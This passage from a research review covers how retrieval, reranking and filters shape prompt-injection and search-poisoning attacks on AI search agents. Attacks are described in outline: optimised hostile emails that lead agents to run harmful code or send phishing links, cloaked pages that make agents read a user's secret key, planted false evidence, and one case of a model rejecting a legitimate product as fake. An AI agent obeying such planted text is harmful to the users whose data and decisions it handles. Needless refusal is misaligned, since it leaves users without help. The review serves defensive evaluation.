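Altering a listing often removed it from the search results. On average, 79.9% of the altered listings stayed in the retriever's top ten, compared with 100% by design when the list was fixed. The instruction-override attack lost the most because its text was unrelated to the product, while the model-written attacks lost the least. CORE-reason did slightly better in the full pipeline than with the fixed list because its text repeats the shopper's query, which raises its ranking in the retriever.

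Testing the model alone can overstate or understate an attack's success rate. TAP succeeded 77.5% of the time when the generator received the listing directly, but 40.3% of the time in the full pipeline. For both CORE attacks, a model-only test would have understated the success rate by 16 to 23 points. Averaged over all seven attacks, the rates are 21.9% for the generator alone and 22.7% for the full pipeline, so a developer who looked only at the averages would conclude that retrieval and reranking make no difference.

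Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations "substantially overstated" the effectiveness of these attacks. Their evidence is strongest for products that started in tenth place. For products that started in sixth place, the average success rate was about 33% both with the old list and in the full pipeline, and two attacks did better in the full pipeline. CORE-reason's success rate rose from 56.0% to 69.5%, and CORE-review's from 58.0% to 66.3%. A page that already ranks fairly well can gain when the search is run again, so any claim about how much protection retrieval gives should take the starting rank into account.

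The table shows that the gradient-based attacks barely worked on the generator alone, though the researchers also describe them as collapsing in the pipeline, where they succeed 2.0% of the time or less. The much higher rates in earlier papers must therefore have other causes as well, such as a different model, prompt or set of products.

### When a reranker helps the attacker

Adding a stage to the pipeline can make attacks more successful. Yin and colleagues isolated the reranker's effect in a separate experiment, using a fixed retrieved list and attacking the product in tenth place. Adding the reranker raised the attack success rate by an average of 16.5 percentage points. The increase was 25.5 points for the instruction-override and model-written attacks but only 4.5 for the gradient-based ones. Passing on only the top five listings instead of all ten then lowered the success rate by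 4.6 points on average.

The reranker can help the attacker because it is also a language model that processes the attacker's text. If the text causes it to rank the listing higher, the listing appears near the top of the generator's context. Tests of the generator alone miss this effect, and the reranker remains vulnerable to the same text if the developer hardens only the generator.

The order of the listings also affects the results, but differently at each stage. The researchers moved the same attacked product from sixth to tenth place in the input and left the other listings' text unchanged. With the instruction-override attack, the reranker became about 35 points more likely to put the product in its top three. The generator, when given the list directly, became 2 to 6 points less likely to recommend it. Frozen-context scores can therefore depend on where the tester put the hostile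 text, and they are hard to interpret if the report leaves out the position.

Other kinds of reranker reduce attacks. The reranker in *SilentRetrieval* (2026) was a cross-encoder, a smaller model trained to score how well a text matches a query. The cross-encoder reduced the share of attacks with a hostile passage in the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%. Larger rerankers reduced it to about 68%, as did combining the original reranker with hybrid retrieval, which mixes word matching and embeddings. A cross-encoder gives a score instead of writing a response, so planted commands have less influence on it, but an attacker can still write text that scores well.

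*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) also reports that many attacks weaken sharply after reranking, and that the results depend on how the system cuts documents into chunks. A hostile instruction may end up in a different chunk from the words that made the document relevant. However, the study includes a new attack designed for chunking and reranking, which did consistently better than the older ones. The weakness of the older attacks is therefore little guide to what an attacker who knows about these stages could do.

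A high rank doesn't guarantee a changed answer either. In *Rag 'n Roll*, one of the earlier end-to-end tests, De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) tried existing ranking attacks on many configurations of a question-answering system. Most attacks succeeded about 40% of the time, and the rate could reach 60% if answers that gave both the attacker's claim and the correct one also counted as successes. The definition of success matters for a search service because a user who reads that a weedkiller is both safe and unsafe around pets has been poorly served, but may at least check.

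De Stefano and colleagues also found that two ordinary hostile documents could be about as effective as one optimised for ranking, so an attacker with several cheap websites may not need technical skill. Adding documents that repeated the correct information made the attacks less effective, so a test with only one accurate source per question can exaggerate the danger.

### Attacks written to be found

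Most of the attacks above began as ways to influence a model or a ranking, and some made the page less likely to be retrieved. An attacker could instead start by writing text for the retriever. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works.

The researchers used 11 public collections on subjects such as finance, medicine and general knowledge, each with between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 ordinary questions per collection, they added one hostile text and checked whether it appeared in the top five results. Without optimisation, the text never appeared there on any collection. When they added a short, machine-optimised string to make it look relevant to the target question, it appeared almost every time on most collections. On the hardest collections, it usually appeared more than 80% of the time if the string was long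 enough.

In both this study and that of Yin and colleagues, text written only to command the model did badly at retrieval, and text fitted to the query did well. The attacker starts with an already relevant product listing in one study and an unrelated instruction in the other. Together, the studies suggest that a frozen-context test overstates the danger from careless attackers much more than the danger from careful ones.

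In the experiments of Chang and colleagues, an attack's success depended on how closely the honest documents matched the question, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. On MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, the fifth-best honest document had an average similarity score of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. A question with many good answers is therefore harder to attack than an obscure one. A tester who uses only popular questions, such as how to treat a weedy lawn, could miss the risk to someone asking about a rare weed or a new product.

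The attacker also needs a reasonably good guess at which embedding model the service uses. Text optimised for one small model from Alibaba's Qwen family reached the top five only 10% of the time when the target used OpenAI's embedding model. Text optimised for OpenAI's model reached the top five 74% of the time on average across the targets tested. Optimising one text cost as little as $0.21, so an attacker could afford to make versions for several models.

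The agent may also reword the user's question before searching, as ChatGPT does. In one test, hostile emails that copied the user's question reached the top five results only about 60% of the time, because the agent often searched for something else. The optimised emails still reached the top five every time.

### The same instruction before and after retrieval

Chang and colleagues then tested whether the retrieved text changed what the system did. In one experiment, they planted a single document containing an instruction to answer "Yes" to any question. Across 11 language models and the 11 collections, the attack worked in most cases, often nearly every time. Larger models were no safer, and models trained to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable.

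In another experiment, the researchers planted one email containing a malicious instruction among those of an employee of Enron, a collapsed energy company whose emails are now a public dataset. They then asked an AI agent ten ordinary questions about the emails. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini, could search the emails, send messages and run code. For comparison, they also ran a version of the experiment that assumed the instruction was already in the context. The table shows some of the attack success rates, as ranges across two optimised versions of the email.

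| Attacker's aim and system | Instruction already in context | Email found by retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Run harmful code, one agent, GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 22–26% |
| Send phishing links to all contacts, one agent, GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 58–84% |
| Spread a self-copying instruction, one agent, GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 46–64% |
| Run harmful code, several agents, GPT-4o | 58% | 72–80% |
| Run harmful code, several agents, GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 36–42% |

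The text tested differs between the two columns, which explains how an attack could work better even though it first had to pass retrieval. The retrieved emails contained extra wording that made them match the question, and this wording can also affect how the agent treats the instruction. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. A cleaner comparison would put the exact optimised email straight into the context and compare the result with that of the full pipeline.

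The rates are also imprecise. Each comes from ten questions repeated five times, and the repeats sometimes varied widely. For example, the 54% in the last row has a standard deviation of 23 points. The increase from 4% to as much as 26% is clearer than the smaller differences, and it is enough to show that "already in context" doesn't always give the attacker's best result.

The multi-agent results suggest that services may be more vulnerable when they split work among several models. GPT-4o ran the harmful code in at most 4% of trials with one agent, but the rate reached 80% when several agents shared the work. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code saw only a request from another agent, not the suspicious email or the user's original question. Testing each model separately would probably miss this kind of failure.

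### Whether better retrieval would stop these attacks

Chang and colleagues tested only retrieval by embeddings, and they acknowledge that hybrid retrieval or a reranker might weaken their attack. No study discussed here has tested their optimised texts in a pipeline like that of Yin and colleagues. Doing so would be the most informative next experiment.

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) provides some evidence on hybrid retrieval from a different attack, which needs two planted documents to appear together in the top five results. On a collection of 67,941 posts from a computer-security forum, 19 of 50 attacks achieved this when the system used embeddings alone, and none did with hybrid retrieval. The planted documents were close to the query in meaning, as measured by the embedding model, but shared too few of its words.

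When Thornton optimised the documents for both methods, 20% to 44% of the attacks passed, depending on how the system weighted the two methods. That test used a sample of only 2,000 documents, so the rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier 38%. But it shows that the zero rate came from attacks aimed at another kind of retriever. A developer who reported only the zero rate would make hybrid retrieval look much safer than it is.

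Thornton also tested five language models on 15 scenarios each. The planted documents led GPT-5.3 to give actionable attack instructions in 46.7% of its answers and Llama 4, an open model from Meta, to do so in 93.3%. He describes this as an end-to-end evaluation, but the models received the planted documents in a prepared context, so this report classes it as a frozen-context test. The rates may not apply to users who ask harmless questions, because the target questions were themselves suspicious, such as how to bypass a company's login system.

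### Detecting hostile pages before the model reads them

A service can also add a filter between the search results and the generator. Yin and colleagues tried three ready-made detectors on their seven attacks. The best, Meta's Prompt Guard, recognised instruction override well but missed almost every CORE listing. The CORE attacks were the most effective in the full pipeline.

The researchers then trained Prompt Guard further on examples from 104 queries. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The paper's introduction gives the score as 97.3% and the detailed results give it as 96.9%, both for a test set in which half the listings were hostile. When about one in ten was hostile, the average F1 score fell to 81.2%, and about 29% of alarms were false.

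Hostile pages are probably much rarer than that on the open web. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one page in 1,000 is hostile, and that a detector catches 95% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 3% of honest ones. In 100,000 pages, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 2,997 false ones. The training examples also covered all seven attacks, so the test didn't show how well the detector would handle an unfamiliar attack or an attacker who rewrote a listing to evade detection.

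In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) built a filter that uses information about the search as well as the page. It combines how relevant a page is to the query, how much it looks like search spam, and how likely it is to contain instructions into one score. If the score is too high, the filter withholds the page and takes the next result.

The researchers tested it on 5,183 scientific abstracts with 300 queries, planting four kinds of hostile page for each query. Some had titles stuffed with search terms, some opened with a summary tailored to the query, some copied a relevant abstract, and some had search terms in hidden fields. With BM25, the share of hostile pages that reached the top ten fell from 94% (1,129 of 1,200) to 16% (190). The reduction was also about 83% with the other two retrievers. Ranking quality for ordinary queries hardly changed.

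The filter wrongly withheld 0.59% to 0.65% of honest results, slightly above the 0.5% limit the researchers had used to set it. If each answer uses ten pages and the errors are independent, about 6% of answers would lose at least one honest source. The errors might also fall repeatedly on the same publisher, which an average would not show.

Some attacks got past the filter much more often than others. Pages with tailored summaries reached the top ten in 21% to 23% of cases. With hybrid retrieval, half of the pages whose planted instruction resembled a question about a text's sentiment also reached the top ten. Such instructions are harder to distinguish because many legitimate pages contain questions. The attack pages were fixed in advance, so nobody tried to adapt them to the filter.

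### Exposure is not the same as hijacking

The follow-up in the SearchInject study may be its most useful part for evaluators because it produced no successful attacks. Zhou and colleagues chose 104 cases in which the hostile page reached the top five without the filter. They ran two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, each with an ordinary prompt and with one that labelled the retrieved text as untrusted. The filter removed the hostile page in 83 cases and failed to remove it in the other 21.

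The researchers then checked whether the models had carried out the planted task. With each model and prompt, they confirmed no hijacks with or without the filter, and four cases remained unresolved each time. The filter clearly reduced exposure, the chance that the page reached the context, but there were no confirmed hijacks for it to prevent. An 80% reduction in exposure in these cases therefore doesn't show that the filter made users 80% safer.

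The result also doesn't establish that the pages were harmless. Even if none of the four unresolved cases was a hijack, a true hijack rate of almost 3% could still produce zero successes in 104 independent cases. If all four were hijacks, the observed rate would be 3.8%. The cases weren't fully independent either, because they reused 13 kinds of planted task.

The models may have been too weak for some of the tasks. On ordinary questions from the same study, they gave the correct answer only 38% to 52% of the time. Some outputs looked like attempted hijacks but didn't do what the planted instructions asked. One instruction asked for a simple cipher, which the answers didn't contain. A more capable model might have managed the cipher, or it might have recognised the instruction and ignored it.

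The measurement also has problems. The two people who were supposed to review the answers independently were unavailable, and the researchers fixed their automated checks after seeing preliminary labels. The original candidate records and trained filter are unavailable, so others can't rerun the experiment from them.

The follow-up also leaves out persuasive false content. Zhou and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model carried out a separate planted task, so a false answer drawn from a page that contained no instructions would not have counted.

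### What the closed test collections leave out

Most of these experiments used small or older models. Yin and colleagues used one model with 8 billion parameters, partly because earlier work had found it vulnerable. The follow-up by Zhou and colleagues used models about half that size. Chang and colleagues included GPT-4o, but it is much older than the models OpenAI now trains against injection. Readers cannot assume that any of the success rates apply to a current commercial service, although the way one stage affects the next is more likely to carry over.

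The collections were also closed, and each hostile text went straight into the index without being crawled. The product listings had no customer ratings, sales figures or brand reputations. The scientific abstracts were ranked without links, publication dates or publisher reputations. Such signals could keep out a newly created page, but they might help an attacker who bought an old domain or paid for links.

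None of the three main studies used live search rankings. In the shopping study, the researchers chose a starting position of sixth or tenth, but a new website might start far lower. The results therefore don't measure how likely a live service is to retrieve a hostile page.

Some newer test systems add other missing parts of the pipeline. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) starts with the processing of web and social-media pages, so it can show whether hidden text survives cleaning. It reports changes in search rank separately from effects on the answer. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) uses hybrid retrieval and open models larger than Qwen3-8B. It reranks up to 50 candidates and passes 12 to the generator. Its clean and manipulated conditions differ in only one document, which makes it easier to trace a changed answer to that document.

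These are still laboratory systems. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of attempts to influence AI search answers, notes similar limits in several other studies, including the use of simulated search engines and prepared contexts and the lack of tests on commercial engines. For SAFESEARCH, Dong and colleagues instead planted an unreliable page among real search results. This method includes the variety of the live web but still guarantees that the hostile page is among the results.

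## Tests that plant an unreliable page among real search results

### How SafeSearch produces a test case

Dong and colleagues used language models to write most of SafeSearch. OpenAI's o4-mini took a description of a risk and invented a realistic situation where a user might encounter it. It then wrote a harmless question, a target consequence (the bad answer the test tries to produce), instructions for building a misleading web page, and a checklist for judging the answer. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote the page and dated it to the time of the test.

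In one published case, the user asks whether the European Medicines Agency has recently approved a new Alzheimer's drug and how well it works. The planted page is meant to make the model say that the agency has approved "AlzCure", which doesn't exist, and that its efficacy is above 80%. The page imitates an official press release, with invented trial results and references that nobody can check, and contains no instructions to the model. The checklist has five items, including whether the answer states that the agency approved AlzCure, gives a specific figure above 80%, and cites the made-up journal article.

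A good result on a generated case gives no information about the agent if the planted page is too weak to mislead any model, and a bad result can't be attributed to the page if the agent would have given the bad answer anyway. The researchers therefore ran each case on a baseline agent, Qwen3-8B with a single search, once with the planted page and once without. They kept the case only if the target consequence appeared with the page and not without it, and continued until they had 60 cases for each of five risks.

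| Risk | Target consequence | Cases generated to get 60 | Average attack success rate, simple search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | The answer recommends a product regardless of its quality | 192 | 65.3% |
| Bias | The answer reinforces a stereotype | 330 | 62.3% |
| Harmful output | The answer gives dangerous advice | 867 | 58.8% |
| Prompt injection | The answer includes text that a planted instruction asked for | 883 | 55.3% |
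| Misinformation | The answer presents a false claim as fact | 318 | 72.9% |

Only the prompt-injection cases in SafeSearch depend on instructions in the planted page, so most of its cases test the harm that false or slanted content can do by itself. Misinformation was the most effective of the five categories, and prompt injection was the least effective.

The filter kept 300 of the 2,590 generated cases. All 300 had already misled a model, so they are not a typical sample of bad web pages. The choice of baseline model also affects the scores. In a separate experiment with advertising cases, the researchers separated 27 that misled GPT-5-mini on its lowest reasoning setting from 108 that misled only Qwen3-8B. When they retested GPT-5-mini with more reasoning, the attack success rate was 30.9% on the first group and 6.2% on the second. Comparisons between agents on the same cases are therefore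 more informative than the rates themselves.

### Running and judging the test

The researchers' software sits between the agent and its search tool. On the agent's first search, the software adds the planted page after five real Google results. Any later searches return only real results, which gives the agent a chance to check the page's claim. The attack works slightly less often when the page is listed last. With GPT-4.1-mini and a single search, it succeeded 90.5% of the time from last place and 94.6% from first place.

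GPT-4.1-mini also judged the answers against the checklists. Two of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand, and each agreed with the model at least 96% of the time. On another set of 500 answers, five judge models from several developers gave attack success rates between 45.0% and 47.6%, so the choice of judge has little effect on the results.

As a control, the researchers judged the agents' answers to the same questions with no planted page. On average, only 0.81% of these answers contained the target consequence. This is strong evidence that the planted pages caused nearly all the failures in the main test. Such evidence is hard to get from a live service, where the search results keep changing.

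The study tested 17 models, each in up to three agent designs. In the simple search workflow, the software searches once for the user's exact words and passes the results to the model. With tool calling, the model decides whether to search and what for, up to three times. The deep-research design splits the question into several searches, reviews the results and can search again, for up to three rounds. The table shows some of the attack success rates, each averaged over three runs of the 300 cases.

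| Model | Simple search | Tool calling | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.7% | 11.0% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.8% | 4.6% | Not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5 | 18.4% | 5.0% | Not tested |
| Average of all models tested | 63.1% | 49.3% | 38.9% |

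The rates in the study range from 4.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 90.5% for GPT-4.1-mini. All these models date from 2025 or earlier and have newer successors, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

Models with similar overall scores can have different weaknesses, which a developer comparing only those scores would miss. With simple search, misinformation succeeded in 35.6% of runs against GPT-5 and 18.1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, while advertising succeeded in 13.9% and 35.0%, respectively.

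Small differences between scores may also mean little, because the rate for GPT-4.1-mini with tool calling varied from 77.8% in the main results to 74.6% in an experiment on search budgets and 66.6% in two checks of the method.

### Why more searching helped

Only five models were tested with all three designs. Their average attack success rate was 68.6% with simple search, 56.8% with tool calling and 38.9% with deep research. A further experiment with GPT-4.1-mini suggests that the number of searches matters more than the design. The tool-calling agent failed in about 74% of runs whether it was allowed up to three, six or nine searches, because it often stopped early. When the researchers forced it to use every search, the rate fell to 49.9% with three searches and 36.7% with nine. Deep research with nine forced searches had a rate of 46.2%.

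GPT-5-mini also did worse with deep research than with tool calling, at 16.1% against 4.9%. Deep research uses a simple search agent for each search, and GPT-5-mini's rate as a simple search agent was 18.9%, so that agent's mistakes may have carried over into the deep-research results.

The deep-research design protected much better against planted instructions than against false claims. For GPT-4.1-mini, the injection rate was 88.9% with simple search and 9.4% with deep research, while the misinformation rate fell only from 96.7% to 77.2%. A likely reason is that a separate step writes the final report from the workers' findings. That step can drop a stray phrase that a worker was told to print, but a false claim that a drug was approved looks like a finding worth keeping. A developer who tested only injection would therefore overestimate how well the design protects against unreliable pages.

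Users would have trouble noticing these failures. With tool calling, a model's ratings of how useful the answers seemed averaged 92.2 out of 100 with the planted page and 91.4 without it.

### Warnings and filters

Dong and colleagues added a reminder to the agent's prompt to review search results critically because they may be unreliable, but this made little difference. Using GPT-4.1-mini as a separate filter to remove suspicious pages roughly halved the attack success rate, although the filter caught only 44.2% of the planted pages.

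The same model could therefore recognise many pages as unreliable when that was its only task, yet as a search agent it repeated the claims from about nine pages in ten. If both figures apply to the same cases, at least a third of the pages misled the agent even though the model could identify them as unreliable. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge-action gap. They also found that the filter mostly caught pages that were barely disguised as genuine, so it would probably do worse against a careful attacker.

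To find out why GPT-5-mini's rate was low, the researchers examined 842 summaries of its reasoning. The attack succeeded in 106 of 715 cases (15%) when the summary discussed the credibility of sources, and in 44 of 127 (35%) when it didn't. This fits their explanation, but doesn't prove that discussing credibility made the model safer.

Another of their figures looks wrong. They report that attacks succeeded in 151 of the 178 cases in which the model did not reflect on the search results. Adding the successes in the remaining cases gives 274, but their two other counts for the same 842 answers each give 150. Swapping the successes and failures in the 178 cases would bring the total to 150, and would also remove the apparent benefit of reflection.

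### What the success rates leave out

SafeSearch mainly measures the chance, in the earlier formula, that a page changes the answer once it is in the context. Dong and colleagues likewise warn against treating their rates as estimates of how often deployed services fail.

In the simple search workflow, the page always reaches the model, but a tool-calling agent sees it only if it searches. *AdaSearch* (2025) trained a small model to search only when it needed to, then tested it on SafeSearch's harmful-output cases with the bad page as the first search result. Attacks succeeded in 76.7% of cases, compared with 91.7% for Search-R1, an agent that searches more readily. The new agent searched in 80% of cases and Search-R1 in 97%. If attacks succeed only when the agent searches, the success rate in cases where it searched was about 96% for the new agent and 95% for Search-R1, so the new agent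 saw the bad page less often but was no better at judging it.

This is consistent with the finding that more searching helps. An agent that never searches won't see the unreliable page, one that searches once sees it with little to check it against, and one that keeps searching may find evidence that contradicts it. But an agent that doesn't search may lack the information it needs to answer questions about recent events.

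In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a survey with its own experiment, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) class SafeSearch's attacker as someone who controls a place in the search results, as an advertiser or a compromised search provider might. Such an attacker has more power than an ordinary website owner. They describe the method as a compromise between testing on the real web and using simulated collections. Real-web tests are hard to repeat and could harm users, while results from simulated collections are hard to compare because they depend on each collection's size, ranking method and mix of pages. They also describe WARP, an attack that changes about 13 words on a user-written page that research agents already retrieve often. In simulations, the agents retrieved the page in 57% to 76% of runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of reports. An attacker who can edit a popular forum page may therefore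 have a much better chance of getting it into a report than one with a new website.

SafeSearch also makes the attack easier to resist in some ways. Every agent sees the same page, so nobody tailors it to a particular model or revises it after a failure. By default, the researchers didn't ask for persuasive writing, and the success rate rose when they did. Planting the page in the third search instead of the first also raised the rate. Because some choices favour the attacker and others favour the agent, the rates are neither an upper nor a lower limit on the risk from a real service.

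Dong and colleagues left out closed commercial services because their software has to intercept the search tool. They argue that these services are unlikely to be immune, since a language model still processes the results. That is plausible, but commercial services may have their own ranking and filters, which SafeSearch did not test.

Developers could run this test on their own services before launch. Testing a tool-calling agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash on all 300 cases cost $8.53, excluding small search fees, and $6.41 of that went to cases and pages that other tests can reuse. But Luo, Chen and colleagues found no end-to-end poisoning test of a commercial deep-research product among the 34 studies they classified, though other researchers have measured commercial AI search services in different ways.

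### Bad results that nobody planted

The two field observations mentioned earlier suggest that unreliable results also occur naturally, but both are rough. The estimate that 4.3% of top results came from content farms or similar sites depends on GPT-4.1, which wrote a plausible query for each of 1,000 fictional people and then judged the Google results. It flagged sites mainly for shallow content, missing sources or heavy advertising. A content farm may be unhelpful without being false, and a well-made false press release might not look like a content farm.

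In the health experiment, turning search on changed 46 of Qwen3-8B's 1,000 answers, and the shifts towards risky treatments often followed anecdotal blogs. Some of the changes may be due to chance, because a model can give different answers when asked the same question twice.

Qwen3-8B with simple search was also included in the main test, where the planted pages succeeded 85.5% of the time. The two results measure different things, but 85.5% is so far above 4.6% that quoting the planted-page rate as the risk of an ordinary search would be misleading. The 4.6% figure could still matter for a popular service, because it came from questions that nobody was attacking.

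### Pages that only AI agents receive

SafeSearch's software gives the planted text to the agent as another search result, without fetching it from a web server. The test therefore can't show what happens when a server sends different content depending on who requests the page. Zychlinski attacked this fetching step in his 2025 experiment.

Zychlinski's server showed only agents a page that required a secret key and gave the command for reading the key from the user's machine. He admits that including the command made the request look more suspicious. The server then supplied the real documentation, so the user would see only a finished task.

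All three models he tried, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the page's instructions, but he doesn't report the number of trials or the error rate of the server's agent detection. He also doesn't compare the attack with the same request on an uncloaked page, so the experiment doesn't show how much the cloaking added.

The result for GPT-5 Fast is still informative because a request for a key fits naturally into the task of reading protected documentation. In SafeSearch, GPT-5 with tool calling resisted every planted instruction, but those instructions typically asked for a marker phrase unrelated to the user's question. Although the two set-ups differ in other ways, a model that ignores irrelevant commands may still follow one that looks like a normal step in its work.

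A test that includes cloaking must serve the planted page from a real server and record what each kind of visitor receives. Zychlinski suggests, but did not test, security crawlers that imitate different visitors and agents that vary their identifying details so that servers can't easily recognise them.

### Agreeing sources and newer models

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an attacker plants several pages, rather than the single page used in SafeSearch. Its benchmark, SearchGEO, has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The attacker wants the agent to recommend a particular product or service. The researchers ran each question once with clean results and six times with different planted material, which replaced the first result or the first three. Each of the 13 models therefore faced 308 cases,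 and most of the models were newer than those in SafeSearch.

| Planted material | Average attack success rate, 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False search summary of a neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three sources that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
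| Three sources that cite one another | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest overall rate, 31.4%. GPT-5.4-mini's was 0.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product. These rates are much lower than most of SafeSearch's, but they aren't evidence of progress, because the cases differ and Chen and colleagues describe no filter that kept only cases that had already misled a model. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model in both studies, had similar rates of 12.5% in SearchGEO and 11.0% with tool calling in SafeSearch.

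As in SafeSearch, false evidence worked better than instructions. When the researchers hid both kinds of text in the same parts of the page, the false evidence succeeded about eight times as often with Gemini 3 Flash. A defence that looks only for instructions would miss the false evidence.

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of planted sources. When the sources seemed independent and agreed, the rate for Gemini 3 Flash was 39% with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same source or changing its position in the list had almost no effect. An attacker with three cheap websites could therefore succeed much more often than SafeSearch's single-page test suggests. Extra searching may also help less if the later results include more of the attacker's sites.

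A defence prompt told the agent to examine sources, check them against one another and look for injected instructions. It helped more here than SafeSearch's reminder did, lowering the rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. Its more detailed advice may explain the difference, but the models and cases also differed.

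### Failures that a success rate hides

A yes-or-no score can miss part of an attack's effect. In one SafeSearch example, a user asks for the protein bar with the best ratio of protein to sugar. GPT-5's answer includes the planted brand, with a warning that the information comes from a niche site that reads like promotion. Dong and colleagues present this as the safe answer of a pair. It's clearly better than Qwen3-8B's unqualified recommendation, but a hurried user might still buy the bar.

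Chen and colleagues measured these partial effects with a score from 0 to 1 for how far an answer moved towards the attacker's aim. When the three sources cited one another, 15.0% of the attacks that officially failed still moved the answer by at least 0.3 compared with the clean results.

A model can also have a low attack success rate because it is too suspicious. The researchers asked two of the safest models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. With clean search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well. After the researchers planted three sources praising a made-up add-on, Claude still refused in all ten cases, while GPT-5.4-mini gave the exact command to install it in all ten.

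GPT-5.4-mini had almost never failed in the main test. Chen and colleagues suggest that the GPT models rely heavily on what they learned in training, since they search so little. That would help them with questions about established products but leave them vulnerable on questions about new ones. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a score on one kind of question holds for another.

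*The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested the same weakness in an artificial collection of websites. A single plausible false article at the top of the results made the accuracy of six leading models collapse, even though they had unrestricted access to true information. The models searched little more than usual, and their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

Planted content can also change what the agent looks for. Luo, Chen and colleagues planted text with no instructions, only a made-up measure for comparing products. A page about weedkillers might, for example, present an invented "regrowth score" as the standard test. The agent may then add the measure to its research plan and judge every product by it. Across 3,520 research runs in an offline simulation, the planted text made the attacker's product the top choice in 16% to 28% of reports. Prompt injection and ordinary promotional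 writing had almost no effect with the same resources.

Injection detectors failed against this attack, as did a rule that kept follow-up searches close to the user's question. Asking the agent to verify its findings reduced the attack's success rate but made the reports less useful. Labelling each piece of information with its source did not have this drawback, but an attacker could get round the defence by planting the made-up measure on several websites.

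## Measurements of live AI search services and of the open web

SafeSearch left out commercial services, but an outsider can test one by querying it as an ordinary customer and checking its answers against existing reference data, such as a list of known fraudulent websites. Those answers come from the service's real index, ranking and filters, which no laboratory pipeline reproduces.

### Fraudulent sites in the answers of seven services

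Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested seven services this way in *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, a later, retitled version of *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*. The services were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot, TextCortex, Grok (from Elon Musk's xAI) and two Chinese services, Doubao and Kimi. The researchers began with 24,037 web addresses that three threat databases, PhishTank, ThreatBook and LevelBlue, had listed as malicious. They dropped dead sites, sites without a valid certificate, and links to file storage, address shorteners and domain sellers, which left 791. Further checks left 325, from which they drew 100 at random. Most dealt with everyday subjects such as popular software, streaming and cryptocurrency.

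For each site, GPT-4o picked five keywords from the page's title, headings and description, then turned them into a natural question. For a site about MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, it turned the keywords into a question about how to use MetaMask. The researchers also tried a third kind of query, in which the user pastes in a web address.

Because the keywords came from the malicious page, the queries matched its wording unusually well. Luo and colleagues argue that the queries are realistic because volunteers rated the questions 4.49 out of 5 for naturalness on average, and 92.8% of the keywords had measurable search traffic on Google. The traffic figure shows that people search for these keywords, but not that they combine them as the fraudulent page does. The results therefore apply to searches for which a fraudulent site is a strong candidate, not to typical searches.

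The researchers sorted the answers into four levels:

- **Main risk:** the answer cites a malicious address without a warning.
- **Warning risk:** the answer cites one but warns the user or suggests the official site.
- **Source risk:** a malicious address appears only in the list of sources.
- **No risk:** no malicious address appears.

Overall, 47% of responses contained a malicious address somewhere, and 34% cited one in the answer itself. The 34% probably includes citations with warnings, because on keyword queries only Grok cited malicious addresses without a warning more often than that. Grok gave 41 of these "main-risk" answers in 100 queries, TextCortex 34 and Kimi 32. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points either way, so repeating the test could easily change the services' order.

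The source lists also give a rough view of what each service retrieved before the model wrote its answer. ChatGPT Search found an average of 3.04 malicious addresses per keyword query and Grok found 3.60, while the others found about two or fewer. ChatGPT Search and Grok also listed the most pages, about 15 and 25 per query. But ChatGPT Search cited only 13.2% of its malicious addresses in the answer, compared with 70.7% for Perplexity. Doubao cited 67.6%, but usually with a warning.

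ChatGPT Search therefore found more bad pages than most of its rivals but passed on a smaller share of them. An outsider can't tell whether the model identified the pages as bad, a filter removed them, or the service cites few of the pages it finds. Copilot is even harder to judge because it didn't display a separate source list. None of its answers could be classed as source-risk, which partly explains its good overall result.

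### How the wording of the query changes the result

Full questions were safer than keywords on five of the seven services. ChatGPT Search returned no malicious address for 39 of 100 keyword queries and 60 of 100 questions. Doubao and Kimi did worse on questions. They refused some queries containing words such as "gambling", but answered when a phrase like "where can I find reliable information about" came first. Testing only keywords would have made these two services look safer than they were for most users. In the researchers' survey of 120 people, 83.1% of those who had used AI search preferred full questions, 43.2% keywords and 21.2% web addresses (they could choose more than one).

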